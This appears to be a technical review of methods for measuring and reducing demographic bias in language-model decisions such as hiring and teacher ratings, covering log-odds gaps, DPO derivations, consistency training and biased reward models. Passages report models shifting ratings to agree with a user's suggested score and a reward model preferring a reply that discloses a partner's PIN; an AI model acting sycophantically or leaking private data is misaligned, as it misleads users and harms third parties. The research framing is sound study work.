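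Selecting everyone who is qualified breaks the four-fifths rule, because group B's selection rate is only two-thirds of group A's. Selecting five from each group means rejecting a qualified person from A and accepting an unqualified one from B. The coin toss achieves both kinds of equality and is useless to the employer. In this example, no better policy could achieve both. Let q be the probability of selecting a qualified applicant and u the probability of selecting an unqualified one, the same for both groups. Equal selection rates then require

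0.6q + 0.4u = 0.4q + 0.6u

which is true only when q = u. The model would have to ignore qualifications.

This conflict does not appear in matched pairs. Each résumé is in both arms, so the two groups have identical qualifications, and equal probabilities give equal average rates. The conflict can appear when the model screens real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. The usual argument for equal selection rates is that earlier discrimination may have caused this difference, and a model that uses only the résumé would pass on its effects. One compromise is equal opportunity, which requires the model to select the same share of qualified applicants from each group.

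A merit label can also conflict with equal probabilities. If managers used to interview Emily and reject Lakisha with the same résumé, training on their decisions teaches the model to do the same. Even if the labels are accurate, a model trained only for accuracy would use a cue that helps to predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, that the rest of the application doesn't reveal.

Requiring equal probabilities has a different weakness. It doesn't specify how high the probabilities should be, so a model that answers "No" to everyone meets the target. For hiring, the most defensible choice is probably to require equal probabilities and set their level with a trustworthy merit label. Without such a label, the developer could use the model's original answer to a version without the cue. That version should contain comparable information, given how much an additional section helped applicants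 in Singapore.

### When different answers are correct

Equal treatment is the wrong target for some questions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of a clothing store that bans employees from wearing headwear. US law may require the store to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that had learned to always treat the two the same would get the law wrong.

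The test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should, and is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of those and the distinctions the model wrongly draws in the second half. For example, a model with 600 correct distinctions out of 1,000 and 200 unwarranted ones would score 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

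Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness tests, one of them DiscrimEval, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on these measures. Wang, Phan and colleagues also tested three larger models with four different prompts instructing them to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For instance, models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it.

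Those experiments used instructions rather than training, and their questions named the groups openly, so they don't establish that training on names would cause the same errors. But the risk is plausible, because a reward for equal answers contains no information about when to make an exception. A developer should at least run the legal questions before and after training. These questions cover 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times. Because rewordings of one scenario are not independent evidence, the researchers calculate error margins by resampling whole scenarios.

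Four of the eight sets depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. DiscrimEval also contains a value judgment, because two of its 70 questions are about whether to go on a date, and its scoring treats any preference for a particular gender or age as discrimination. A developer who used every question as a training target would adopt that view.

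### Calculating the log-odds gap

For decisions that should be equal, the log-odds gap measures how far apart the two arms are. The calculation takes log P(Yes) minus log P(No) in each arm and subtracts one result from the other:

gap = [ln P₁(Yes) − ln P₁(No)] − [ln P₂(Yes) − ln P₂(No)]

Suppose P(Yes) is 0.60 for Emily and 0.50 for Lakisha. Emily's odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, so her log-odds are ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Lakisha's odds are 1, so her log-odds are zero. The gap is about 0.405 in Emily's favor.

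Tamkin and colleagues use log odds because percentage points would understate a gap near 0% or 100%, as with GPT-3.5-turbo's callbacks. If P(Yes) for Emily were 0.95, the same log-odds gap of 0.405 would put Lakisha's at about 0.927. The difference is 2.3 percentage points instead of ten, though the odds still differ by a factor of 1.5. Developers should report the average size of the gap alongside the signed average, because opposite gaps can cancel out, as they nearly did for GPT-oss-120b.

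Some providers don't supply the probabilities, so the developer has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers per arm, a gap of 0.405 has a standard error of about 0.29, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 1,000 answers per arm, the standard error falls to 0.09.

DiscrimEval fits a regression to the log odds across all 70 decisions and compares each group with a 60-year-old White man. One version states race and gender, and another suggests them through names and pronouns. Both state the person's age as a number, so even the name version isn't purely implicit. When race and gender were stated, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and disfavored people over 60. The race effects were much smaller with names, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant.

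Claude may have treated names more equally than labels, but the names were also a weak cue for race, and ambiguous names can make a model look fairer than it is. Human raters recognized only 57.8% of the Black names as Black, and names such as Jada Williams were ambiguous.

Tamkin's group also checked whether reducing the gap changed the decisions in other ways. Instructions not to discriminate reduced the average gap to about 0.15, and the new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. The same check would be useful after training, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap, but its decisions would have zero or undefined correlation with the old ones.

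### Order effects and random variation

When a model chooses between two people, the order in which they appear can affect its choice more than anything about them. The standard remedy is to ask again with the order reversed. Suppose a model chooses Emily with probability 0.90 when she comes first and 0.14 when she comes second. The log odds of choosing her are 2.20 and −1.82. Their average, 0.19, measures the preference for Emily, and half their difference, 2.01, measures the advantage of coming first. This assumes that coming first adds the same amount to either person's log odds. Recording only the winner would give each person one win and miss the preference for Emily.

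The answers a task allows also affect the measured gap. When Chen and Xiao prohibited ties, the models they tested mostly chose the candidate listed first. Candidates from minority backgrounds were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity, which Chen and Xiao call spurious, disappeared. Forcing a choice exaggerates the effect, since it can turn a tiny preference into a win. But allowing ties could also hide a small preference that would matter to an employer with one vacancy. Reading the answer probabilities with the candidates in both orders would avoid much of this problem.

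Switching from rankings to ratings can also change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the choice between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. A developer who changes the answer format between the tests before and after training could mistake the effect of the new format for a reduction in bias.

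Even with the format fixed, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Ul Haq and colleagues measured this by scoring 572 résumés seven times each before adding any cues. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. The standard deviation of a résumé's score across runs was 4.11 points out of 100 for Luna, 1.43 for Sol and 0.50 for JEV. On average, 29.6% of the résumés on Luna's usual five-person shortlist dropped off it in any one run.

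After the researchers added a name or stated a demographic group, between 24.5% and 50.0% of the résumés on Luna's shortlist fell out of the top five. Given the baseline, much of this could be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the demographic details. The comparison is only approximate, because the baseline rescored every résumé in the pool, while the demographic test rescored one at a time.

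The baseline also shows how small an effect the test can detect. If the random errors in two runs are independent, the difference between Luna's scores for one résumé has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.11, or about 5.8 points. Averaging over 572 résumés reduces this to 0.24, so an average effect smaller than about half a point is hard to distinguish from zero. For JEV, the limit is about 0.06 points. This explains why JEV's advantage of 0.12 points for résumés marked "female" was statistically significant, while Luna's larger advantage of 0.33 was not. The lack of a significant effect in Luna is therefore not evidence that it is fairer than JEV.

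Repeated runs miss some kinds of instability. Laya gave identical scores in all seven runs, yet adding one line about a person's name or group pushed between 11.8% and 23.5% of its shortlisted résumés out of the top five. This happened for all groups, including reference groups such as White and male applicants. A baseline should also include harmless edits, such as replacing one White man's name with another's, to show how much the model reacts to any change in the text.

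## Direct preference optimization on matched decisions

DPO is the easiest preference method to try once a developer has matched pairs and a measured gap, because it needs only a fixed dataset. The obvious dataset marks "Yes" as the preferred answer for every qualified applicant, whether the applicant is named Emily or Lakisha. Those labels are fair, but training on them may leave the gap unchanged, because the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model separately for each applicant.

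### The loss function

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it. Z(x) is a constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β allows larger changes.

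Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The researchers combined this with the Bradley-Terry model of choice. In that model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is σ(d), where d is the difference between their rewards and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. That leaves the DPO loss:

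L = −E [ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

The preferred response is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and E is the average over the dataset. Each log ratio measures how far the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability since training began. The loss falls as the preferred response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, and each update gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected response has the higher log ratio.

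### What the loss does to a gap

For a decision with two possible answers, this loss has a simple solution. The solution below is derived from the loss and is not a published finding. It assumes unlimited labels and a policy that can fit each prompt without affecting any other.

Let ℓ be the policy's log-odds of "Yes" for one prompt, and let ℓ_ref be the reference model's. When "Yes" is the preferred answer, the expression inside σ is u = β(ℓ − ℓ_ref). When "No" is preferred, it is −u. If a share q of the labels prefers "Yes", the average loss is

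−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u)

This is smallest when σ(u) = q, which means that u = logit(q), where logit(q) = ln [q/(1 − q)]. The ideal policy's log-odds are therefore

ℓ = ℓ_ref + logit(q)/β

Subtracting one arm from the other gives the gap after training:

gap = reference gap + [logit(q₁) − logit(q₂)]/β

If both arms have the same q, the last term is zero and the reference gap is unchanged. The table applies this to the earlier example of Emily and Lakisha.

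| Share of "Yes" labels in both arms | P(Yes), Emily | P(Yes), Lakisha | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| q = 0.5, any β | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| q = 0.9, β = 1 | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.405 |
| q = 0.9, β = 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.405 |

In the last row, training adds (ln 9)/0.1, or about 22, to both log-odds. The chance of a "No" is then about two in ten billion for Emily and three in ten billion for Lakisha. An employer would interview both, and a test that measures the gap in percentage points would find none. But the gap in log-odds is unchanged, and training has only moved both applicants far from the point where that gap affects the decision. A weaker application might bring the chance of a "No" back towards 50%, where the gap could matter again.

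Unanimous labels (q = 1) don't help. There is no finite solution, so both log-odds keep rising until the developer stops training. They rise at the same rate because u starts at zero in both arms, no matter how unequally the reference model treats them.

Under the same assumptions, supervised fine-tuning on the same labels would give both applicants the same probability when their labels are equal, because its loss has no reference model and is smallest when P(Yes) = q. DPO's loss measures change from the reference model, so that model's unequal treatment of the applicants is part of the baseline.

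A real model uses one set of weights for every prompt, so training on Emily's application also changes the answer to Lakisha's, and the gap could shrink or grow. The derivation describes what the loss rewards and doesn't predict the result of a particular run, but it does mean that fair labels don't guarantee a smaller gap. The reinforcement learning method in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead computes a single reward from both arms. *BiasGRPO* (2026) also proposes an alternative to DPO, presenting GRPO as a better compromise for reducing bias.

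### Small biases in the labels

The same formula shows how sensitive DPO is to labels that differ between the arms. At β = 0.1, a difference of only 0.04 in logit(q) closes the 0.405 gap, which corresponds to 50% "Yes" labels for Emily and 51% for Lakisha. If annotators instead accept Emily 52% of the time and Lakisha 50%, the ideal policy's gap grows from 0.405 to about 1.2.

Unbiased annotators can cause a similar error by chance. With 1,000 labels per arm and an even split, sampling error alone gives the final gap a standard error of about 0.9. A larger β, early stopping, or sharing what the model learns across many prompts would reduce the amplification.

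In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tried to separate annotators' biases from their judgments of quality. They changed DPO by giving each annotator a number that represents their preference for some attribute of a response. A vote for a response with an attribute the annotator likes counts for less in training, while a vote against the annotator's usual preference counts for more.

A test of BA-DPO on social bias used an existing preference dataset, with a signature added to the end of each response. The first name suggested a gender and a race, Black or White. The test simulated 60 annotators whose votes favored particular groups by a known amount. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favored signature from an even start to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of that shift. With real annotators, who favored longer answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the shift.

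Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone can't reveal a bias that all the annotators share, because the same votes would result if the attribute really did make responses better. They therefore assume what the attribute's rate should be. By default, the trained policy keeps the reference model's rate, but the developer can set a target instead, such as equal rates for both groups.

For a hiring gap, the default would preserve the inequality that the developer wants to remove. Ferrara and colleagues also put the name in the response, while in a hiring decision the name is in the prompt, so it is the same for "Yes" and "No" and the correction would cancel. The mathematics allows a developer to avoid this by defining the attribute as "accepts an applicant with a Black name", but the experiments covered only signatures, length and formatting.

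### Choosing the preferred answer

Identical labels contain no information about the gap, so a dataset meant to close it has to capture how the answers change with the cue. Early work on DPO and bias had a different aim. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) pairs a respectful completion with a biased one for each of about 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion. For a prompt about reducing crime, for example, the preferred completion recommends attention to socioeconomic factors, and the rejected one recommends concentrating on areas that are often mostly Black or Latino.

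Allam trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that had received no human-feedback training. The best of several loss functions was identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Accuracy on BBQ rose from 0.50 to 0.65, but this gain is probably overstated because Allam chose the loss function by its BBQ score. On BOLD, which measures toxicity in open-ended text, average toxicity fell slightly, from 0.020 to 0.018, but it rose from 0.0144 to 0.0164 in text about race and from 0.0469 to 0.0613 in text about religion.

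None of these benchmarks involves a decision about a person. Pairs like Allam's would not penalize a polite rejection of Lakisha, because its wording would pass as respectful. Human feedback made GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes more favorable but barely changed its covert ones, so there is little reason to expect that improving a model's language will make its decisions fairer.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, began with about 1,500 medical questions that didn't mention the patient's demographics and had a teacher model, Google's Gemini, answer them. They then added a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to each question and had the model they were training answer it twice. A separate model measured how close each answer was in meaning to the teacher's, and the closer one became the preferred response.

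The researchers trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on yes-or-no decisions about pain treatment, specialist referrals and medical imaging, and on ratings of patients in triage. Every case stated the patient's gender and race. The differences between groups shrank in every model and task. Before training, the medical model OpenBioLLM's answers differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on six of the ten imaging questions, with a maximum of 35. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions didn't fall much. Using each model as its own teacher also worked, though slightly less well.

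This is encouraging because the training questions differed from the test decisions. But Poulain and colleagues measured the yes-or-no gaps as differences in probability, which can shrink while the log-odds gap stays the same. They also acknowledge that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the fairer one. Two answers can use nearly the same words but recommend opposite treatments, and a similarity score may give that difference too little weight.

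The study used SimPO (simple preference optimization), a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, this removes the reference gap from the solution, so equal labels would produce equal log-odds. That may give SimPO an advantage over DPO for matched decisions, but the study didn't compare the two.

### Training towards the neutral answer

A developer can also build preference pairs without a teacher or human labels. The model answers the same application with and without the name. Its answer without the name becomes the preferred response to the named application, and its answer with the name becomes the rejected one. DPO then moves the model from its biased answer towards its neutral one.

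The derivation extends to this method and shows a risk of overcorrection. Suppose that the model's log-odds of "Yes" are a without the name and b with it. Pairs of identical answers teach nothing. Among the remaining pairs, logit(q) = a − b, so the ideal policy's log-odds for the named application are

b + (a − b)/β

With β = 1 this equals a, and the model treats a named applicant exactly as it treats an anonymous one. With β = 0.1 the correction is ten times too large. If the anonymous application has log-odds of 0.20, about halfway between Emily's and Lakisha's, Emily's chance of a "Yes" would fall from 0.60 to 0.16 and Lakisha's would rise from 0.50 to 0.88.

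Training normally stops long before it reaches this solution, and the gap passes through zero on the way. Developers who use such pairs should therefore track the sign of the gap during training, and stop when it is near zero or choose a larger β.

### Debiasing-DPO

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, tested pairs like these on judgments about teachers. They had models rate seven aspects of teaching, three on a 7-point scale and four on a 3-point scale, from transcripts of US mathematics lessons that experts had already scored. They added a statement before the transcript that should not affect the rating. Each of the seven kinds of statement had a positive and a negative version, and they measured bias as the average rating with the positive version minus the average with the negative one.

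They tested GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four smaller open-weight models. The last column gives the largest shift any of the seven models showed on a 7-point scale.

| Context | Positive and negative versions | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 10 years of teaching mathematics, or none | 1.06 |
| Formal education | At least six graduate-level classes, or no relevant classes | 1.48 |
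| Certification | Completed a teacher education program, or had no formal training | 1.21 |
| Educational attainment | Graduate degree and national certification, or a basic certificate | 0.24 |
| Demographics | White woman, or Black man | −0.63 |
| The user's role | The teacher in the transcript, or a coach | 0.57 |
| The user's own rating | The highest score, or 1 | 2.82 |

The headline figure of 1.48 points is Gemini's shift in response to formal education. GPT-5 shifted almost twice as much in the test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), in which the user suggested a rating. The more accurate commercial models were often more sensitive to the added statements than the smaller models.

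All seven contexts were stated outright, though the user's role only implied that a teacher would like a high score. No name, dialect or hobby suggested the teacher's race or gender, so the study tests stated attributes rather than implicit cues.

On the 7-point scales, every model rated the White woman below both the Black man and a Black woman, so gender can't be the whole explanation. Wang's group also found an advantage for Black candidates when résumés stated their race. The size of the gap is less certain, at least for Gemini, whose results are inconsistent. For classroom management, Gemini rated the White woman 0.47 points below the Black man and 0.30 below the Black woman, which implies a gap of 0.17 points between the Black man and the Black woman, but comparing those two directly gave a gap of 1.01.

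Changing the prompt did little to help. Nam and Demszky told GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, "Only consider information relevant to the task." In ratings of classroom management, this raised the effect of the teacher's experience from 0.37 to 0.45 in GPT-5 and from 0.36 to 0.43 in Llama. Asking for reasoning before the score cut this effect to 0.08 in Llama, but it raised the effect of the user's role in GPT-5 from 0.36 to 0.49. The statement about the teacher could affect the reasoning as well as the score. Models wrote about the teacher's strengths when the statement was positive and found more faults in the same lesson when it was negative.

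Standard DPO removed most of the bias, but it also made the ratings useless. The researchers tested two versions on four open-weight models (Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B). One version trained the model to prefer the expert's score to its own biased score, and the other trained it to prefer its own neutral score. In five of the eight runs, the trained model gave every transcript the same rating. In the other three, its ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The DPO loss allows this because it only rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the preferred answer can remain improbable.

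Their own method, Debiasing-DPO, makes two changes. The model writes out its reasoning along with its score, once with the irrelevant statement and once without. Both responses are then paired with the prompt that contains the statement, with the neutral one as preferred. The second change is a supervised term that trains the model to give the expert's score when it sees the transcript alone:

L = L_DPO + 0.1 · L_SFT

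The preference term trains the model to ignore the statement, and the supervised term ties its ratings to the quality of the lesson. A similar combination of equal treatment and a trustworthy merit label makes sense for hiring. However, this method depends on expert scores, and few employers have anything as good.

Nam and Demszky trained the models only on statements about experience, then tested them with new statements of the same kind. The table gives their results for instructional support, which is how well the teacher uses discussion to deepen understanding. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the model's ratings with that of the experts' ratings.

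| Model | Effect of experience, before and after | Correlation with experts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 to 0.05 | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 to 0.04 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 to 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.21 |

These results produce the reported average reduction of 84% in bias and average gain of 52% in accuracy. The reduction in bias is similar in all four models, which makes it fairly convincing. The gain in accuracy comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose by 163% from near zero, while the other three models gained 16% on average. Even after training, no correlation was above 0.23, and the typical error of Qwen2.5 7B grew from 1.51 to 1.80 points. The main achievement is reducing bias without lowering the models' already low accuracy.

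The comparison also doesn't show what prevented the constant ratings. Debiasing-DPO differs from the neutral-score version of standard DPO in both the reasoning and the supervised term, and either could have been responsible. The training data printed in the paper's appendix has the same 20 favorable statements under the headings for positive and negative experience. This is probably a copying error, but readers can't check what the negative statements were.

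### Contexts that the training left out

After training on experience alone, the models were also less sensitive to other statements about the teacher's qualifications. The effect of formal education fell in all four models, for example from 0.94 to 0.12 in Llama 3.2 3B. Across formal education, certification and educational attainment, bias shrank in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where educational attainment had no effect before training, but afterwards the model rated better-qualified teachers 0.27 points lower. The effect also changed sign in two of the other 11 cases. These reversals are consistent with overcorrection at β = 0.1, although the experiment can't confirm the cause.

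The results for demographics were mixed, but better than Nam and Demszky's summary suggests. The effect of describing the teacher as a White woman instead of a Black man went from −0.47 to −0.07 in Qwen2.5 3B, from −0.46 to −0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B and from −0.11 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, but from −0.11 to −0.24 in Qwen2.5 7B. No demographic statement appeared in the training data, so the first three models had learned something broader than ignoring experience. The Qwen2.5 7B result suggests that training on one attribute can worsen bias on another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports the same problem after DPO against gender bias.

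Sycophancy was harder to change. The influence of the user's own rating fell in two models and rose in the other two, reaching 3.83 points in Qwen2.5 7B. In three of the four models, the user's role had a larger effect after training. Nam and Demszky suggest that experience, education and certification all affect ratings through the teacher's apparent competence, while the effects of demographics and sycophancy depend on other associations. If so, developers shouldn't expect training on qualifications to make a model treat teachers equally regardless of name.

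### Consistency training

Supervised fine-tuning can use the same neutral answers without a rejected response. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5-turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model first answered a clean multiple-choice question with its reasoning. The researchers then added a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that a particular answer might be right, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. If the model learns to reproduce its clean answers in both arms, both get the clean probability, which in principle avoids the surviving gap and the overshoot in the DPO derivation.

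The "biases" in this study are misleading features of a prompt, unrelated to social groups. Before training, the model chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. After training, the difference was 3 points, a reduction of 86%. Eight other kinds of bias, which were not included in the training, fell by an average of 37%. In a control model trained on its own answers to questions without misleading features, the corresponding reductions were 28% and 12%, so some of the benefit came from the additional training itself.

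Training with a single wording of the hint reduced the other biases by only 20% on average, and training with many paraphrases worked much better. This supports using many names for each demographic group. The method did almost nothing to reduce the tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because position bias has no explicit text for the model to learn to ignore. A name is explicit text, but dialect runs through everything a person writes, so dialect bias may be closer to position bias.

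In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared consistency training with DPO on four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each DPO pair, the preferred response was to a clean question, and the rejected response was to the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but it was the least effective method on Gemini, so a DPO result from a 2-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much larger one. Consistency training made all the models less sycophantic without reducing their general knowledge.

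They also trained the model's internal activations. The loss penalizes the distance between the activations for a prompt with a suggestion and those for the same prompt without it, over the final stretch of text that the two share. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training on responses. In hiring, it would train the model to process the rest of Lakisha's application as if it had never seen her name, which would be close to the race blindness that Sun and colleagues warned about.

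Both kinds of consistency training need a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well. As Irpan and colleagues point out, the training only strengthens good behavior the model already has. For example, if the model underrates career changers whose applications have no name, consistency training will teach it to underrate them equally whether they are named Emily or Lakisha.

A clean prompt is hardest to make when the cue is dialect, because dialect can't be removed without changing the rest of the text. The closest substitute is a translation into standard English, which Kondapally's group used with mixed results. The translation must preserve the meaning and level of detail, or the model will learn to copy a judgment about a different text.

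## Reward models that respond to demographic cues, and how to constrain them

A reward model's scores can change in response to a name or a dialect. Whether this makes the policy's decisions less equal depends on which scores change, because the standard training method leaves part of each score arbitrary.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss determines

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which DPO also uses. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

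L = −E [ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Suppose a reward model scores "Yes" at 1.5 and "No" at 0.5 for Lakisha's application. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer "Yes" with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred "Yes" and 1.31 if they preferred "No". Over many comparisons, training moves the difference towards the value that best fits the annotators' choices.

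Suppose Emily's identical application gets 4.5 for "Yes" and 3.5 for "No". The difference is still 1, so the loss is the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding a constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt does not change the predicted preference. Emily's "Yes" scores three points more than Lakisha's, but that gap does not affect the loss. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* concludes that scores for different prompts need not share a common scale.

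The formula for the ideal RLHF policy, given earlier with DPO, shows which differences do matter. Let D be r(Yes) − r(No) for one applicant. Reinforcement learning adds D/β to that applicant's log-odds, which gives

gap after training = reference gap + (D₁ − D₂)/β

In the example, D is 1 for both applicants, so the gap stays at 0.405 even though their "Yes" scores differ by three points. If Emily's scores were instead 1.6 and 0.5, her D would be 1.1, and with β = 0.1 that difference of only 0.1 in D would increase the gap to about 1.4.

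The formula also implies that reinforcement learning with a fair reward model, one for which D is the same in both arms, leaves the reference gap unchanged. The same is true of DPO with equal labels.

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and argues that it can improve annotation quality because the responses tend to differ more. The argument isn't about fairness, but such comparisons would help put scores on one scale, which would be useful for any method that directly compares Emily's scores with Lakisha's.

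### Reactions to a stated identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, much of it from Reddit forums, where upvotes indicate which of two answers readers preferred. They then added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response. The added sentences state an identity explicitly, and the responses are free text rather than decisions.

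The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they gave the model the same answer twice with different prefixes, so an unbiased model would choose each version half the time. In the second, they put different prefixes on the better and worse answers and measured how often the model still chose the better one. The table shows the second test's results for Llama 2 7B, trained on data from a legal advice forum.

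| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | None | 88% |
| None | "I am a woman." | 61% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | 79% |

When the answers were identical, this model scored the woman's version above the unmarked one 98.8% of the time and above the man's version about 90% of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." about 79% of the time. These figures measure how consistent the preference was, not how strong, because any difference in score counts as a win. The changes in accuracy are a better guide to strength. On data from a human resources forum, putting the man's prefix on the better answer and the woman's on the worse one cut accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

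Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. They trained seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, and the prefixes strongly affected all of them. Before this training, the base models differed in which groups they favored. Flan-T5 Large, for example, favored "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models consistently favored "woman" and "black". Training on Anthropic's preference dataset, which contains machine-written responses, produced a different ranking, in which unmarked responses generally came first and "white" ranked above "black".

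That is good evidence that the data matters, but the Reddit models also scored every racial prefix above no prefix. Some of the effect may therefore come from having a personal opening rather than from the particular group it names.

The last row of the table is closest to a hiring prompt, in which both answers share the same name. Putting the same prefix on both answers changed this model's accuracy by less than half a point for every gender and race prefix. This is mildly reassuring, although accuracy can stay the same while individual rankings change in both directions.

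Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by making three copies of each training comparison, adding randomly chosen prefixes and keeping the original label. A random prefix is unrelated to which answer is better, so using it doesn't help the model predict the label. In Llama 2 7B, the preferences between groups fell close to zero and normal accuracy barely changed, though the model came to favor unmarked responses more strongly. Training with race prefixes also reduced sensitivity to gender prefixes, but less than training with gender prefixes did. A developer could do the same with names in hiring prompts. If both arms have the same labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when D is the same in both.

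### Reactions to dialect

Dialect is an implicit cue. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They translated the prompts and responses from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language, using rules for grammar and pronunciation.

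All 17 models chose the better response less often after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. In one example, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward model had correctly favored a refusal for the original, but after translation it favored the reply that gave out a PIN.

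The models also scored the mainstream version of a response above its translation. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences), ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which is moderate to large. The models did the same when the prompt was in African American Language, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English however the user writes. Mire and colleagues don't assume that users would object to mainstream answers, and they cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot as less trustworthy when it used that language.

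Results on human-written text were much less consistent. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no significant difference. The rule-based translations may have scored badly partly because they read awkwardly. In an earlier check, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of such translations at only 3.01 out of 5. But the tweets had no prompts and were unlike the text that reward models normally score, so this result isn't conclusive either. The drop in accuracy is more worrying for decisions, although awkward translations may also have contributed to it.

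*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* changed only the prompt and kept the responses fixed, as a matched hiring pair does, which neither earlier study did. It found a shift in the scores from Skywork, an open reward model. Reward models may be especially sensitive to demographic cues when the prompt concerns an occupation. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested reward models for generated images on matched images of people who differed mainly in race or gender. About 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences in score named an occupation. The effect was weaker when the images included more context, such as a uniform or a workplace.

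### Fairness as a constraint on the reward

Random prefixes work only for cues that a developer can insert into the data. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead limit how much the reward model's performance may differ between groups. Their method, FARO, assigns each group i a performance measure q_i. A reward is τ-fair if

|q_i − q_j| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j

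Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss subject to this limit. Choi and colleagues allow a small positive τ because exact equality is often unattainable.

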